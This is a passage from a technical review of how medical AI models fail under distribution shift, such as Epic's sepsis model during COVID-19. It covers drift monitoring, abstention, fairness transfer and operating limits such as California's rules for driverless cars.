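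Real changes seldom involve only one kind of shift. Yang and colleagues compared their X-ray collections and found statistically significant differences between sites in every distribution they examined, including the images and the disease rates. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) proposes statistical tests to identify which kind of shift has occurred. An analyst might test whether images of patients with the same diagnosis still differ between two hospitals. If they do, prevalence shift alone cannot explain the change. This test needs diagnoses from both hospitals, but the review *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that a new hospital will most likely have no expert labels, because they are expensive.

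### A bound on the error in use

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has sepsis, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do in a new setting. If *ε*ₛ(*h*) is the share of cases that model *h* gets wrong in the training setting and *ε*ₜ(*h*) the share it gets wrong in use, then

*ε*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *ε*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d*(*s*, *t*) + *λ*.

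The middle term, ½*d*, measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. Any two models of the same type as *h* disagree at some rate in each setting, and ½*d* is the largest difference between those two rates over all possible pairs of such models. An analyst can estimate the distance without any diagnoses by training another model to predict which setting a record came from. The more accurate that model is, the greater the estimated distance.

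The last term, *λ*, is the smallest total error, *ε*ₛ + *ε*ₜ, that any single model of that type could achieve across the two settings. If it is large, no model of that type does well in both.

The proof compares *h* with this best shared model, *h*\*. In use, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½*d* higher in use than in the training setting. In the training setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens in at most *ε*ₛ(*h*) + *ε*ₛ(*h*\*) of cases. Adding these terms gives the bound, where *λ* is the sum of the error rates of *h*\* in the training setting and in use.

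In a simplified case, one patient in ten arrives with the same fever and fast breathing, and a sepsis model classifies everyone else correctly. Before an epidemic, 80 per cent of the feverish patients have sepsis. During it, just as many patients have these symptoms, but a virus causes most of the fevers and only 20 per cent have sepsis. A model that flags all the feverish patients is wrong for 2 per cent of all patients before the epidemic and 8 per cent during it. A model that flags none of them is wrong for 8 per cent before and 2 per cent during. The two error rates add up to 10 per cent for both models, so *λ* is 10 per cent. The inputs are the same in both periods, so *d* is zero. For the model that flags them all, the bound allows an error of up to 12 per cent during the epidemic, and the actual error is 8 per cent.

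Rules on label quality and the amount of data mainly reduce the first term, the error in the training setting. A rule that data must represent the intended setting, as in Article 10, reduces the distance by making the training data more like the inputs in use. Input checks and limits on where a system may run also reduce the distance, by keeping out cases unlike the training data.

Neither approach removes *λ*. The developer cannot collect cases from an epidemic that has not begun. An input check compares today's records with earlier ones, and in the example they match. The hospital could exclude all feverish patients, but only if it already knew that fever now meant something different, and that would leave the patients who most need a warning system without one. Someone has to retrain the model on new diagnoses or give it another input, such as a virus test, that distinguishes the two causes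 of fever.

The bound is too loose to forecast error. Ben-David and colleagues include an allowance for estimating the distance from a limited sample. For a linear model with 20 inputs and 100,000 records from each setting, that allowance alone adds about 29 percentage points to the bound at 95 per cent confidence. The formula is more useful for working out which kind of measure could fix a given failure.

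### When the disease becomes rarer

A model can become much less useful without making more mistakes. Take a test with 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of people with a disease, and 90 per cent specificity, meaning that it clears 90 per cent of people without it. If *π* is the prevalence, the share of alarms that are correct is

0.9*π* / (0.9*π* + 0.1(1 − *π*)).

At 20 per cent prevalence, 200 of every 1,000 people have the disease. The model flags 180 of them, along with 80 of the 800 healthy people, so about 69 per cent of the people it flags have the disease. At 2 per cent prevalence, it flags 18 of the 20 sick people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only about 16 per cent of the people it flags have the disease. The model and its training data are the same in both cases, and every input may be accurate.

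The test gets 10 per cent of people wrong in both places, so the error rate in the Ben-David bound doesn't change, but a nurse answering the alarms would notice a large difference. An inspector who looked only at the training data, or only at individual inputs, would find nothing wrong, because the problem is how many patients at that hospital have the disease.

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals, which makes the arithmetic less reliable. In a 2026 study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, sepsis occurred in 1.8 per cent of the encounters analysed, and 20 per cent of alerts were correct. At the University of Michigan, sepsis was more than twice as common, at 4.1 per cent, yet only 13 per cent of alerts were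 correct. The model wrongly flagged 17 per cent of encounters without sepsis at Michigan, compared with 4 per cent at MetroHealth, probably in part because Michigan's patients had more complex illnesses.

### Epic's sepsis model in new conditions

Epic had plenty of data for the first version of its sepsis model. The data covered 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The encounters came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

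In 2021, Andrew Wong and other University of Michigan researchers published an outside validation of the model, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations of the first version.

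Changed conditions explain only part of this. Michigan's researchers found the AUROC "substantially worse" than Epic had reported, but they used a different definition of sepsis, and one of them said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. The inputs were also a problem. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. Epic could have found that weakness before release by testing the model on only that earlier data.

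The pandemic was a clearer case of changed conditions. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the model after nurses reported too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, write that COVID-19 had fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis, which would make this a case of concept shift.

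Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted a sepsis model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The model flagged 9 per cent of patients a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21 per cent three weeks after it. The share rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and had 35 per cent fewer patients. If the number of patients flagged had stayed the same, this drop would have raised the share only to about 14 per cent. But the number of daily alerts also rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363.

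The study did not check which alerts were correct, so the increase in alerts does not prove that the model became less accurate. The remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. Alert counts alone cannot show whether a ward had more sepsis or more fevers from other causes. The decision to switch off was still reasonable, because hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis and nurses had little time to spare.

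Conditions also change more slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 admissions, the model missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised 7 more false alarms among the other 89. A model retrained on data up to 2016 plus 1,500 recent records without diagnoses missed about as many cases as one retrained on the older data alone.

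Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It outperformed the first at all four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had also fixed much of the problem of inputs that reflect what doctors already suspect. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy under the Sepsis-3 definition when they kept only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. However, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate test.

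The alert threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases still varied by site. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or get far too many alerts. All four health systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study cannot show how the model would perform without this local tuning. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the first version as of August 2025.

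### Whether fairness carries over to a new hospital

A developer may find that a model misses disease more often in one group of patients and correct this before release. Yang and colleagues tested whether such corrections last. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the task, the patient trait to correct for, the training method and its settings. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the rate of the more dangerous mistake. For an enlarged heart, that rate was the share of cases the model missed.

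With ordinary training, that share differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some training methods closed the gap on Boston patients with little loss of accuracy. One gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly, and another discourages the model from encoding which group a patient belongs to.

When the researchers tested the models on X-rays from other places, those that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere. Fairness carried over much less consistently. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait studied, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the link was positive but weak. For fluid around the lungs and age, however, the correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. Choosing the fairest model in Boston can therefore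 mean choosing one of the less fair models for another city. These correlations compare models with one another, so they do not show how large the fairness gap was at any one hospital.

A correction fitted to one hospital may depend on that hospital's mix of patients. Suppose a training method makes up for missed disease in older people by flagging older-looking chests more readily. At a hospital where age and illness are related differently, the same adjustment could be too strong or too weak. Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal features carried the least information about age, race or sex were often the fairest at new sites. Developers can select models on this basis before release, but it doesn't guarantee fairness at a new site.

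Making a model fairer by one measure can also make it less fair by another. For X-rays with no sign of disease, models with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. An auditor would have to decide which gap matters more for the intended use.

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* describes a general hospital that adopts a system already used at a children's hospital. The general hospital needs a new fairness audit because adults and children differ in anatomy and in the diseases they have. Even where the law lets a hospital use patients' ethnicity in the audit, the hospital also needs reliable diagnoses to compare with the model's answers. Wong and colleagues had these records at all four of their health systems and found no major differences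 in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was. The result is encouraging, but each system had tuned the model locally, so it does not show whether a model stays fair when it is moved to a new site.

### Broader data and larger models

Developers can reply that these failures come from narrow data and small models, and that both are improving. The second Epic model partly supports this argument, since its lowest AUROC across the four health systems (0.82) was close to the first version's highest (0.84). The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* cites another model, Sepsis Watch, that performed strongly across different health systems, but says such results remain uncommon.

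Epic's second version combined a more flexible type of model, different inputs and training on local patients, so comparing it with the first version does not isolate the effect of broader data. Local training narrows the data to the hospital where the model will run, which is nearly the opposite of collecting records from everywhere. A hospital with a few thousand admissions a year may not have enough sepsis cases to train the model well.

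Developers can also prepare a model for conditions they expect. Kuhn and Buettner built an agent that uses information about where an image model will run to simulate changes such as dimmer light or a different scanner, then recommends how to retrain the model. An audit costs less than 50 US cents. When the agent audited a melanoma model that had achieved state-of-the-art results in a 2020 competition, modest changes in brightness cut the share of melanomas the model detected from 59 to 47 per cent.

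In tests on tissue slides, X-rays and skin images, retraining on the agent's advice recovered 15 to 25 per cent of the performance that models lost in new settings. If a model's AUROC had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, recovering a quarter of the loss would raise it to about 0.83. The method also works only for changes that someone can simulate. Blurring or darkening a picture does not change the correct diagnosis, so the simulated images prepare a model for covariate shift but not for a disease that has begun to look different.

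Larger models have a mixed effect on the Ben-David bound. A wider choice of possible models can lower *λ*, because one of them may suit both settings. It can also raise *d*, because more pairs of models might disagree in the new setting. In the fever example, even a larger model could not get *λ* below 10 per cent from the same inputs, because identical patients need different answers before and during the epidemic.

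General-purpose models have an advantage when conditions change because they accept new information in words. Guan and colleagues list several ways to keep a medical model's knowledge current, including letting a language model retrieve recent documents. A hospital could supply the missing input without retraining by telling such a model that a new virus is causing fevers on its wards. But someone has to notice the change first, as the nurses did at Michigan in 2020.

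## Checking inputs while a system is running

Software can check the data that go into a model to look for changes like the one at Michigan before nurses notice them. A hospital can check each value against fixed limits, compare each patient with past patients, hold back doubtful outputs for a person to review, or compare this month's patients as a group with an earlier group. These checks don't use confirmed diagnoses, so they can run as soon as the data arrive but cannot measure whether the model is still accurate.

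### Validity checks on a single input

A validity check compares each field of an input with a predefined rule. The rule may require a blood count to be present, a temperature to be between 25 and 45 degrees Celsius, or a laboratory value to be less than a day old. If a field breaks its rule, the software can prompt staff to measure again, substitute another value, or withhold the model's output.

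Range checks are easy to run and catch gross errors, such as a Fahrenheit temperature in a Celsius field. But they would probably miss a weight of 176 pounds entered as 176 kilograms, because 176 kilograms is an unusual but possible weight.

A range check also misses a plausible value from the wrong field. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford's hospitals run models that researchers trained on a copy of the medical records. The copy is several processing steps away from the live record, so engineers have to match its fields to the live ones, as the Mass General Brigham team did for Epic's model. They test the matching by running a model silently, which means it processes live patients' data but staff don't see the results. Corbin and colleagues did this with 12 models that predict laboratory results and found that live performance differed from the estimates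 based on old records.

For images, the check is usually a quality grade. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used photographs of the retina from a Californian screening collection. Human graders had rated 91 per cent of the images at least adequate. A clinic could reject the other 9 per cent and take new photographs before the patient leaves. Even among the images that passed, the model was more accurate on better ones, assigning the correct grade of diabetic eye disease to 89 per cent of the excellent images and 84 per cent of the adequate ones.

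### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An input can pass every validity check and still be unlike anything in the training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that tests for this before it gives a risk score. The software condenses a patient's measurements into a shorter list of numbers, then compares the list with two stored collections, one from septic patients and one from patients without sepsis.

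The comparison uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new case among stored cases by how unusual it is. In its standard form, if *k* of *n* stored cases are at least as unusual as the new one, the new case gets the value

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

If 9 of 999 stored cases are at least as unusual as the new one, *p* is 0.01. Developers choose the lowest acceptable *p*. If a patient does not fit either collection well enough, COMPOSER gives the label "indeterminate" instead of a score.

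Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on records from two US health systems. In the second system's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network set to catch the same share of sepsis cases. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. The ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's method for handling missing data, so the "indeterminate" label may not explain the whole difference.

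A hospital that buys a model rarely has the developer's training data, so it may have to compare its inputs with one another. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study at two National Health Service trusts in the UK. They ran 898 archived chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other through two commercial AI products. The monitoring software ran inside each hospital and shared only summary results. At the first trust, it reduced each image to 27 numbers and measured how far they were from the average, allowing for their normal spread.

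The software flagged 78 of the 898 images, and according to the study, 90 per cent of these had real quality problems. Poor positioning was the most common cause, followed by implants or other medical devices. A radiographer can correct poor positioning by retaking the X-ray, but a device such as a pacemaker will still appear in the new image. The number of flagged images is a poor measure of overall quality, because the researchers set the threshold just above the level that 90 per cent of the images fell below. With a threshold set this way, the software would flag a little under a tenth of almost any collection, however good the images were.

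This kind of detection also misses changes in the mix of familiar cases. Suppose an eye-screening model moves to a clinic where most patients have cataracts. If the training data included some cataract patients, no single new photograph looks unusual. Koch and colleagues call this a hidden subgroup shift and argue that only comparing whole groups can reveal it.

### Abstention and referral to a person

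A system abstains when it gives no answer because the input is unfamiliar or the answer is too uncertain. To detect unfamiliar inputs, the software compares a measure of familiarity with a limit, as COMPOSER does. It detects uncertain answers by checking whether the model's score falls in a middle band, where patients with and without the disease look much alike. Either way, the case should then go to a person.

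Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause. For example, a patient with many missing values might get more laboratory tests, because that patient's low score may be falsely reassuring.

The number of referrals is also a problem. COMPOSER labelled about a quarter of its predictions for non-septic intensive care patients indeterminate. With hourly predictions, a 20-bed unit would have about five such cases every hour, too many for a doctor to review. If nobody reviews them, an indeterminate label has the same effect as no alert. This had little effect in the COMPOSER test, where typically only about 1 per cent of septic patients stayed indeterminate throughout the period in which a warning would have counted.

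A newer version of COMPOSER sends some uncertain cases to a language model first. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how this model checks for 19 possible conditions, including heart failure and influenza, when COMPOSER's score is in a range where few alerts are correct. This reduces doctors' work, but the language model may make its own mistakes on unfamiliar patients.

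### Drift monitoring over batches

Drift monitoring compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch, such as the training data or last year's patients. Two San Diego emergency departments use a simple version to monitor COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report that a dashboard compares the median of each input with upper and lower limits from the training data. Every two weeks, staff also calculate what share of sepsis cases the model caught and what share of its alerts were correct. They agreed in advance how far these figures could fall before they would retrain the model, and had not needed to retrain it when the study appeared.

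Checking each median separately misses changes in how inputs relate to one another. Heart rates and temperatures could both keep their usual medians while fast heart rates stopped accompanying fevers. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, present software that compares whole distributions, including several inputs together. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of

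½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where *P* and *Q* are the shares of cases in each category in the two batches, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*. The distance is 0 if the batches have identical distributions and 1 if they have no values in common. If the share of patients with fever rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the distance is 0.12. Someone still has to decide what distance should raise an alarm.

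An analyst can also train a second model to tell recent inputs from reference inputs, which is the method used to estimate the distance in the Ben-David bound. If the model does better than chance on records it was not trained on, the batches differ.

Koch and colleagues suggest that, after an alarm, the manufacturer look for a cause, such as a new camera or a different patient population. The manufacturer would then check whether the system is still within its intended purpose and whether its accuracy could have fallen, and decide whether to correct anything.

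### How many cases a drift test needs

A drift test can miss a real change if the batch is too small. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size. Suppose a hospital knows the long-run average of a laboratory value and tests whether the recent average differs from it, accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. To detect a shift of *d* standard deviations with 80 per cent power, it needs about

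*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

cases. The average of *n* cases varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√*n* on the same scale. The number 1.96 puts the alarm limit far enough out to keep false alarms at 5 per cent, and 0.84 is the extra distance that takes the average past that limit 80 per cent of the time.

For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the formula gives 196 cases. A hospital that tests 100 patients a day would have them in two days. But if the shift affects only 5 per cent of patients, the overall average moves by 0.01 standard deviations (5 per cent of 0.2). The hospital then needs about 78,000 cases, which would take more than two years.

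If the hospital knew which patients were affected, it could test them separately. It would again need 196 of them, who would arrive among roughly 3,900 patients over about 39 days. The hospital would also have to record the relevant trait and think to check that group. For example, it can easily separate patients whose samples go through one particular machine, but only if the record names the machine.

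More tests also produce more false alarms. If a hospital runs one independent test a day, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it has a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which keeps the overall chance at or below 5 per cent. But with 30 tests, it roughly doubles the number of cases needed to detect the 0.2 shift, from 196 to about 400. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found the same conflict in simulated 30-day monitoring. It also found that the population stability index, a common measure of drift, gave frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples per batch.

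### Tests on retinal photographs and chest X-rays

Koch and colleagues measured how many images a drift test needs. From 130,486 retinal photographs, they drew one batch with the normal mix of patients and another from a single group, such as women only. The best of their three methods trained a model to distinguish the two batches. The false-alarm rate was about 5 per cent.

When the second batch contained only images too poor to interpret, 150 images from each batch were enough to detect the change. When it contained only patients with other eye diseases, or only images of adequate quality, 1,000 images were enough to detect the change every time. A change to women only was much harder to detect, and even with 30,000 training images the test detected it only 79 per cent of the time. These were extreme changes, since a real clinic is unlikely to go from 60 per cent women to 100 per cent,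 and smaller changes would be harder to detect.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. To simulate some changes, the researchers replaced part of a batch with extra patients from one group. With 4,000 images per batch, their test detected 5 per cent extra patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30 per cent extra for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers could not explain the difference. A monitor could therefore warn a hospital later about a change among older patients than about one among young patients.

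Batch size again made a large difference. When the researchers added extra men, the test raised an alarm at 40 per cent extra with batches of 4,000 images, but never with batches of 500. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays. Smaller batches would shorten the wait, but the test would then detect only larger changes.

### Whether an alarm means lost accuracy

An alarm from a drift test means that the inputs have probably changed, but the change may be harmless. Koch and colleagues' model caught 66 per cent of the disease that needed referral in both women and men, so a change in the proportion of women, which was the hardest change to detect, would barely have affected the share of disease it missed. A change towards patients with other eye diseases was easy to detect, but the model caught 82 per cent of the disease that needed referral in those patients, compared with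 58 per cent in the rest, while wrongly flagging slightly more healthy eyes.

Ethnicity could matter much more. The model caught between 50 and 79 per cent of disease, depending on the ethnic group. The lowest figure, for Native American patients, is imprecise because only about 1 per cent of the images came from them. The researchers note that the model was a demonstration and not good enough for clinical use.

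Kore and colleagues used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test. They compared batches of 500 X-rays from different months, and their drift test raised an alarm during the first wave, though with a delay. Meanwhile, the AUROC for the 14 findings that their model predicts stayed about level. COVID-19 was not one of those findings, so the AUROC did not measure whether the model was useful for the new disease. Although the steady AUROC could make the alarm look false, the alarm would have been a good reason for a hospital to ask whether it now needed a different model.

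The best evidence that alarms can indicate real harm comes from *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to predict death within two weeks, using records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, and looked for drift in the model's outputs without using the true outcomes. When they checked the outcomes afterward, the detected shifts coincided with lower accuracy, overall or in particular groups. After doctors at one hospital began ordering two blood tests less often, one for heart failure and one for clots, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower.

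An upgrade to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, raised no alarm at two other hospitals. The lack of an alarm is reassuring only if the upgrade did not harm the model's accuracy. Detection also depended on how the data were batched. The researchers found no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years, but 14-day batches revealed one in April 2020.

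Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models in that time. The sepsis system's AUROC was 0.80 before release, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 afterwards. Its calibration fell sooner. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too timid, went from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69. By the later period, a patient with a predicted risk of 50 per cent had an actual risk of about 40 per cent. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have seen almost nothing wrong for six months. (The system that used radiology images was different, and its AUROC dropped noticeably in the first six months.)

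Missing inputs tracked this decline much more closely than changes in patient demographics did. For the sepsis system, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs was associated with a fall of 0.38 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The figure for demographics was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. In the sepsis system and another for acute care, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and nurses' notes. This is useful because a hospital can count missing values in real time and can often fix the cause. But the study shows only an association, in four anonymised systems at one organisation.

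The evidence supports treating an alarm as a reason to check accuracy, but not as proof that accuracy has fallen. These studies do not report what share of alarms in ordinary use are followed by a real loss of accuracy, so it is hard to say how much time hospital staff should spend on each alarm.

### When the inputs stay the same

Concept shift, in which the same input calls for a different answer, can leave the inputs unchanged. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained before vaccines existed to predict COVID-19 deaths. After vaccination became common, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk. If vaccination status is not among the inputs, a vaccinated patient can have the same inputs as an unvaccinated patient from the year before.

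Better statistics cannot solve this. If two batches have the same distribution of inputs, anything software calculates from the inputs alone also has the same distribution in both. That includes the outputs of a fixed model, so monitoring them would not help either. In the fever example from the previous section, the model would flag as many patients during the epidemic as before it.

A new disease usually changes something else as well, as it did at Michigan, so drift monitoring may still give a warning. To find out whether the model is still right, someone has to compare its predictions with outcomes.

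### Outcomes that arrive late or change with treatment

Outcomes can take weeks to arrive, so a hospital that relies only on them could use a faulty diagnostic model for two months before seeing the first evidence. In Kopanitsa's study, staff usually knew within 1 to 3 days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but a sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days to reach the records, and outpatient diagnoses took 2 to 8 weeks.

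The model can also change the outcomes. One of Kopanitsa's systems predicts whether a patient will go to intensive care within 24 hours. If a nurse acts on a warning and the patient recovers on the ward, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose 100 of 400 warnings are for patients who would go to intensive care without extra treatment, and staff prevent 40 of those transfers. The share of warnings that look correct falls from 25 to 15 per cent, although the model predicts as well as before and has helped patients. The bias can also make a model look better than it is, when sepsis alerts prompt the orders that define sepsis in the records.

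Running the system silently before launch avoids this problem because nobody acts on the output. After launch, a hospital could withhold a random share of alerts and compare the results, which the Stanford software supports. Withholding alerts is ethical only while doctors are unsure whether the alerts help, so it is not a permanent solution.

### Remedies with outputs and small labelled samples

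Some methods look for drift that harms a model's performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) builds on tracking disagreement between models. If several models fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new patients, at least one must be wrong. If they still agree, the change in inputs is probably harmless. The paper's method provably keeps false alarms low under harmless shifts, but it cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

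A hospital can also monitor outputs directly. In the FAMOS study, the software estimated how often each product should report a finding, given patients' age and sex. It then kept a running total of the evidence that the odds had doubled or halved, and raised an alarm when the total crossed a limit. The researchers set each limit by simulation so that about 5 per cent of stable series would cross it. At the first trust, most findings stayed stable, but four crossed a limit, including one product's reports of a mass in the middle of the chest. Some of these alarms may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number.

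FAMOS also recorded how often radiology staff accepted the AI's findings. Acceptance stayed level at the first trust but rose at the second, from about 70 per cent to about 83 per cent over ten sessions, according to the study's statistical model. Staff may have learned that the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not compare the answers with true diagnoses. It also did not test whether acting on an alarm improves anything. Some of its authors work for the company that sells the platform.

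The most direct remedy is for experts to label a small random sample of recent cases. If they review 100 alerts and find 20 correct, the true share of correct alerts is probably between 12 and 28 per cent, which is precise enough to reveal a serious fall in that share. Missed cases are harder to find. If 1 per cent of the patients without an alert have sepsis, a review of 300 of them would find about three.

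Automatic labels can help when experts have labelled only a small sample. *Prediction-powered* methods first estimate the error rate from automatic labels on many records, then correct the estimate using the records that experts have also labelled. Suppose the automatic labels give an error rate of 6 per cent on 10,000 records. On 200 records that experts reviewed, the automatic labels give 5 per cent and the experts' labels give 8. The corrected estimate is 9 per cent, the original 6 plus the difference of 3. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this to continuous monitoring. Its method raises an alarm only when the error exceeds its original level by more than a set tolerance, and it controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) monitors calibration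 in a similar way, but its alarm can also go off when calibration improves.

Drift monitoring is still useful when a hospital labels samples, because the samples have to match the current patients. Kore and colleagues warn about fixed sampling quotas. Suppose 8 per cent of a model's alerts are wrong for men and 20 per cent for women. If reviewers always check alerts for 90 men and 10 women, they will find an error rate of about 9 per cent. If the alerts shift to 90 per cent women, the true rate rises to about 19 per cent, but the reviewers will still find about 9 per cent. With a drift alarm, they would know to change the quotas.

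An alarm can also prompt retraining. Subasri and colleagues found that updating their model after drift alarms worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. During the pandemic, the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model must have fallen to 0.56 or below, close to guessing, so other hospitals should not expect the same gain. Each update also needs recent outcomes, and the researchers used the previous 60 days of data partly because outcomes arrive late.

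These checks require the hospital to keep its inputs long enough. Stanford's software stores each prediction with the data behind it and adds the true outcome once it is known. The FAMOS platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, so if a diagnosis took eight weeks to confirm, the inputs would be gone before anyone could check the prediction. The researchers also lost the second trust's input and output records because they extracted them too late.

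## Limiting where and how a system may operate

A drift alarm goes off only after a system has begun to receive unfamiliar inputs. An operator can also keep the system away from situations where such inputs are likely. Someone first declares the operating conditions, meaning the limits of place, population, equipment or weather within which the system may run. The system or its operator then monitors whether those conditions still hold, and the system stops or hands the task to a person when they don't. A hospital sets a simple limit of this kind when it runs a sepsis model only on adult wards, as do medical device makers when they state a device's intended use.

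Suppose a system meets condition *i* *n*ᵢ times a year, fails in a share *p*ᵢ of those encounters, and causes average harm *h*ᵢ each time it fails. The expected harm in a year is

Σ *n*ᵢ · *p*ᵢ · *h*ᵢ.

Better training data lowers the failure rate, *p*ᵢ, while an operating limit lowers the number of encounters, *n*ᵢ. For example, a fleet of driverless cars that meets 10,000 freeway closures a month and wrongly enters one in a thousand has ten incidents a month. Halving the failure rate leaves five, and keeping the cars off freeways leaves none. If the limit instead requires the cars to turn away whenever they detect a closure, they will still enter the closures they fail to recognise, which may be the same ten.

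### The operational design domain of a driverless car

Engineers call a driverless car's operating conditions its operational design domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) makes this domain part of a company's permit. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules, adopted in April 2026, require a company to state the domain in its application and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The company must also list conditions in which the cars cannot drive reliably, or explain how they would safely stop driving themselves. The rules give snow, fog, wet roads and construction zones as examples.

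To support its application, the company must test first with a safety driver and then without one. Light vehicles must cover at least 50,000 miles at each stage, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe.

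A car can easily detect from its position on a map whether it is about to leave the permitted area, but it needs its sensors or a report from someone else to detect fog or a closed lane. Since July 2026, local emergency officials have been able to send companies an electronic boundary around an incident. The company must then, within two minutes, direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

The application must also describe what a car does outside its domain, such as passing control to a remote driver or making a controlled stop away from traffic. A sepsis model can stop by withholding a score, but a car at 65 miles an hour has to get off the road first, so the rules allow it to keep driving until it reaches a safe place. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) adds that a police detour could take a driverless truck outside its domain, and the truck may then have to stop.

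A company needs the DMV's approval before it adds a type of road or an area, removes a restricted condition, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The DMV can also narrow the domain, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It lifts the restriction once it is satisfied, based on the company's data, that the company has dealt with the fault.

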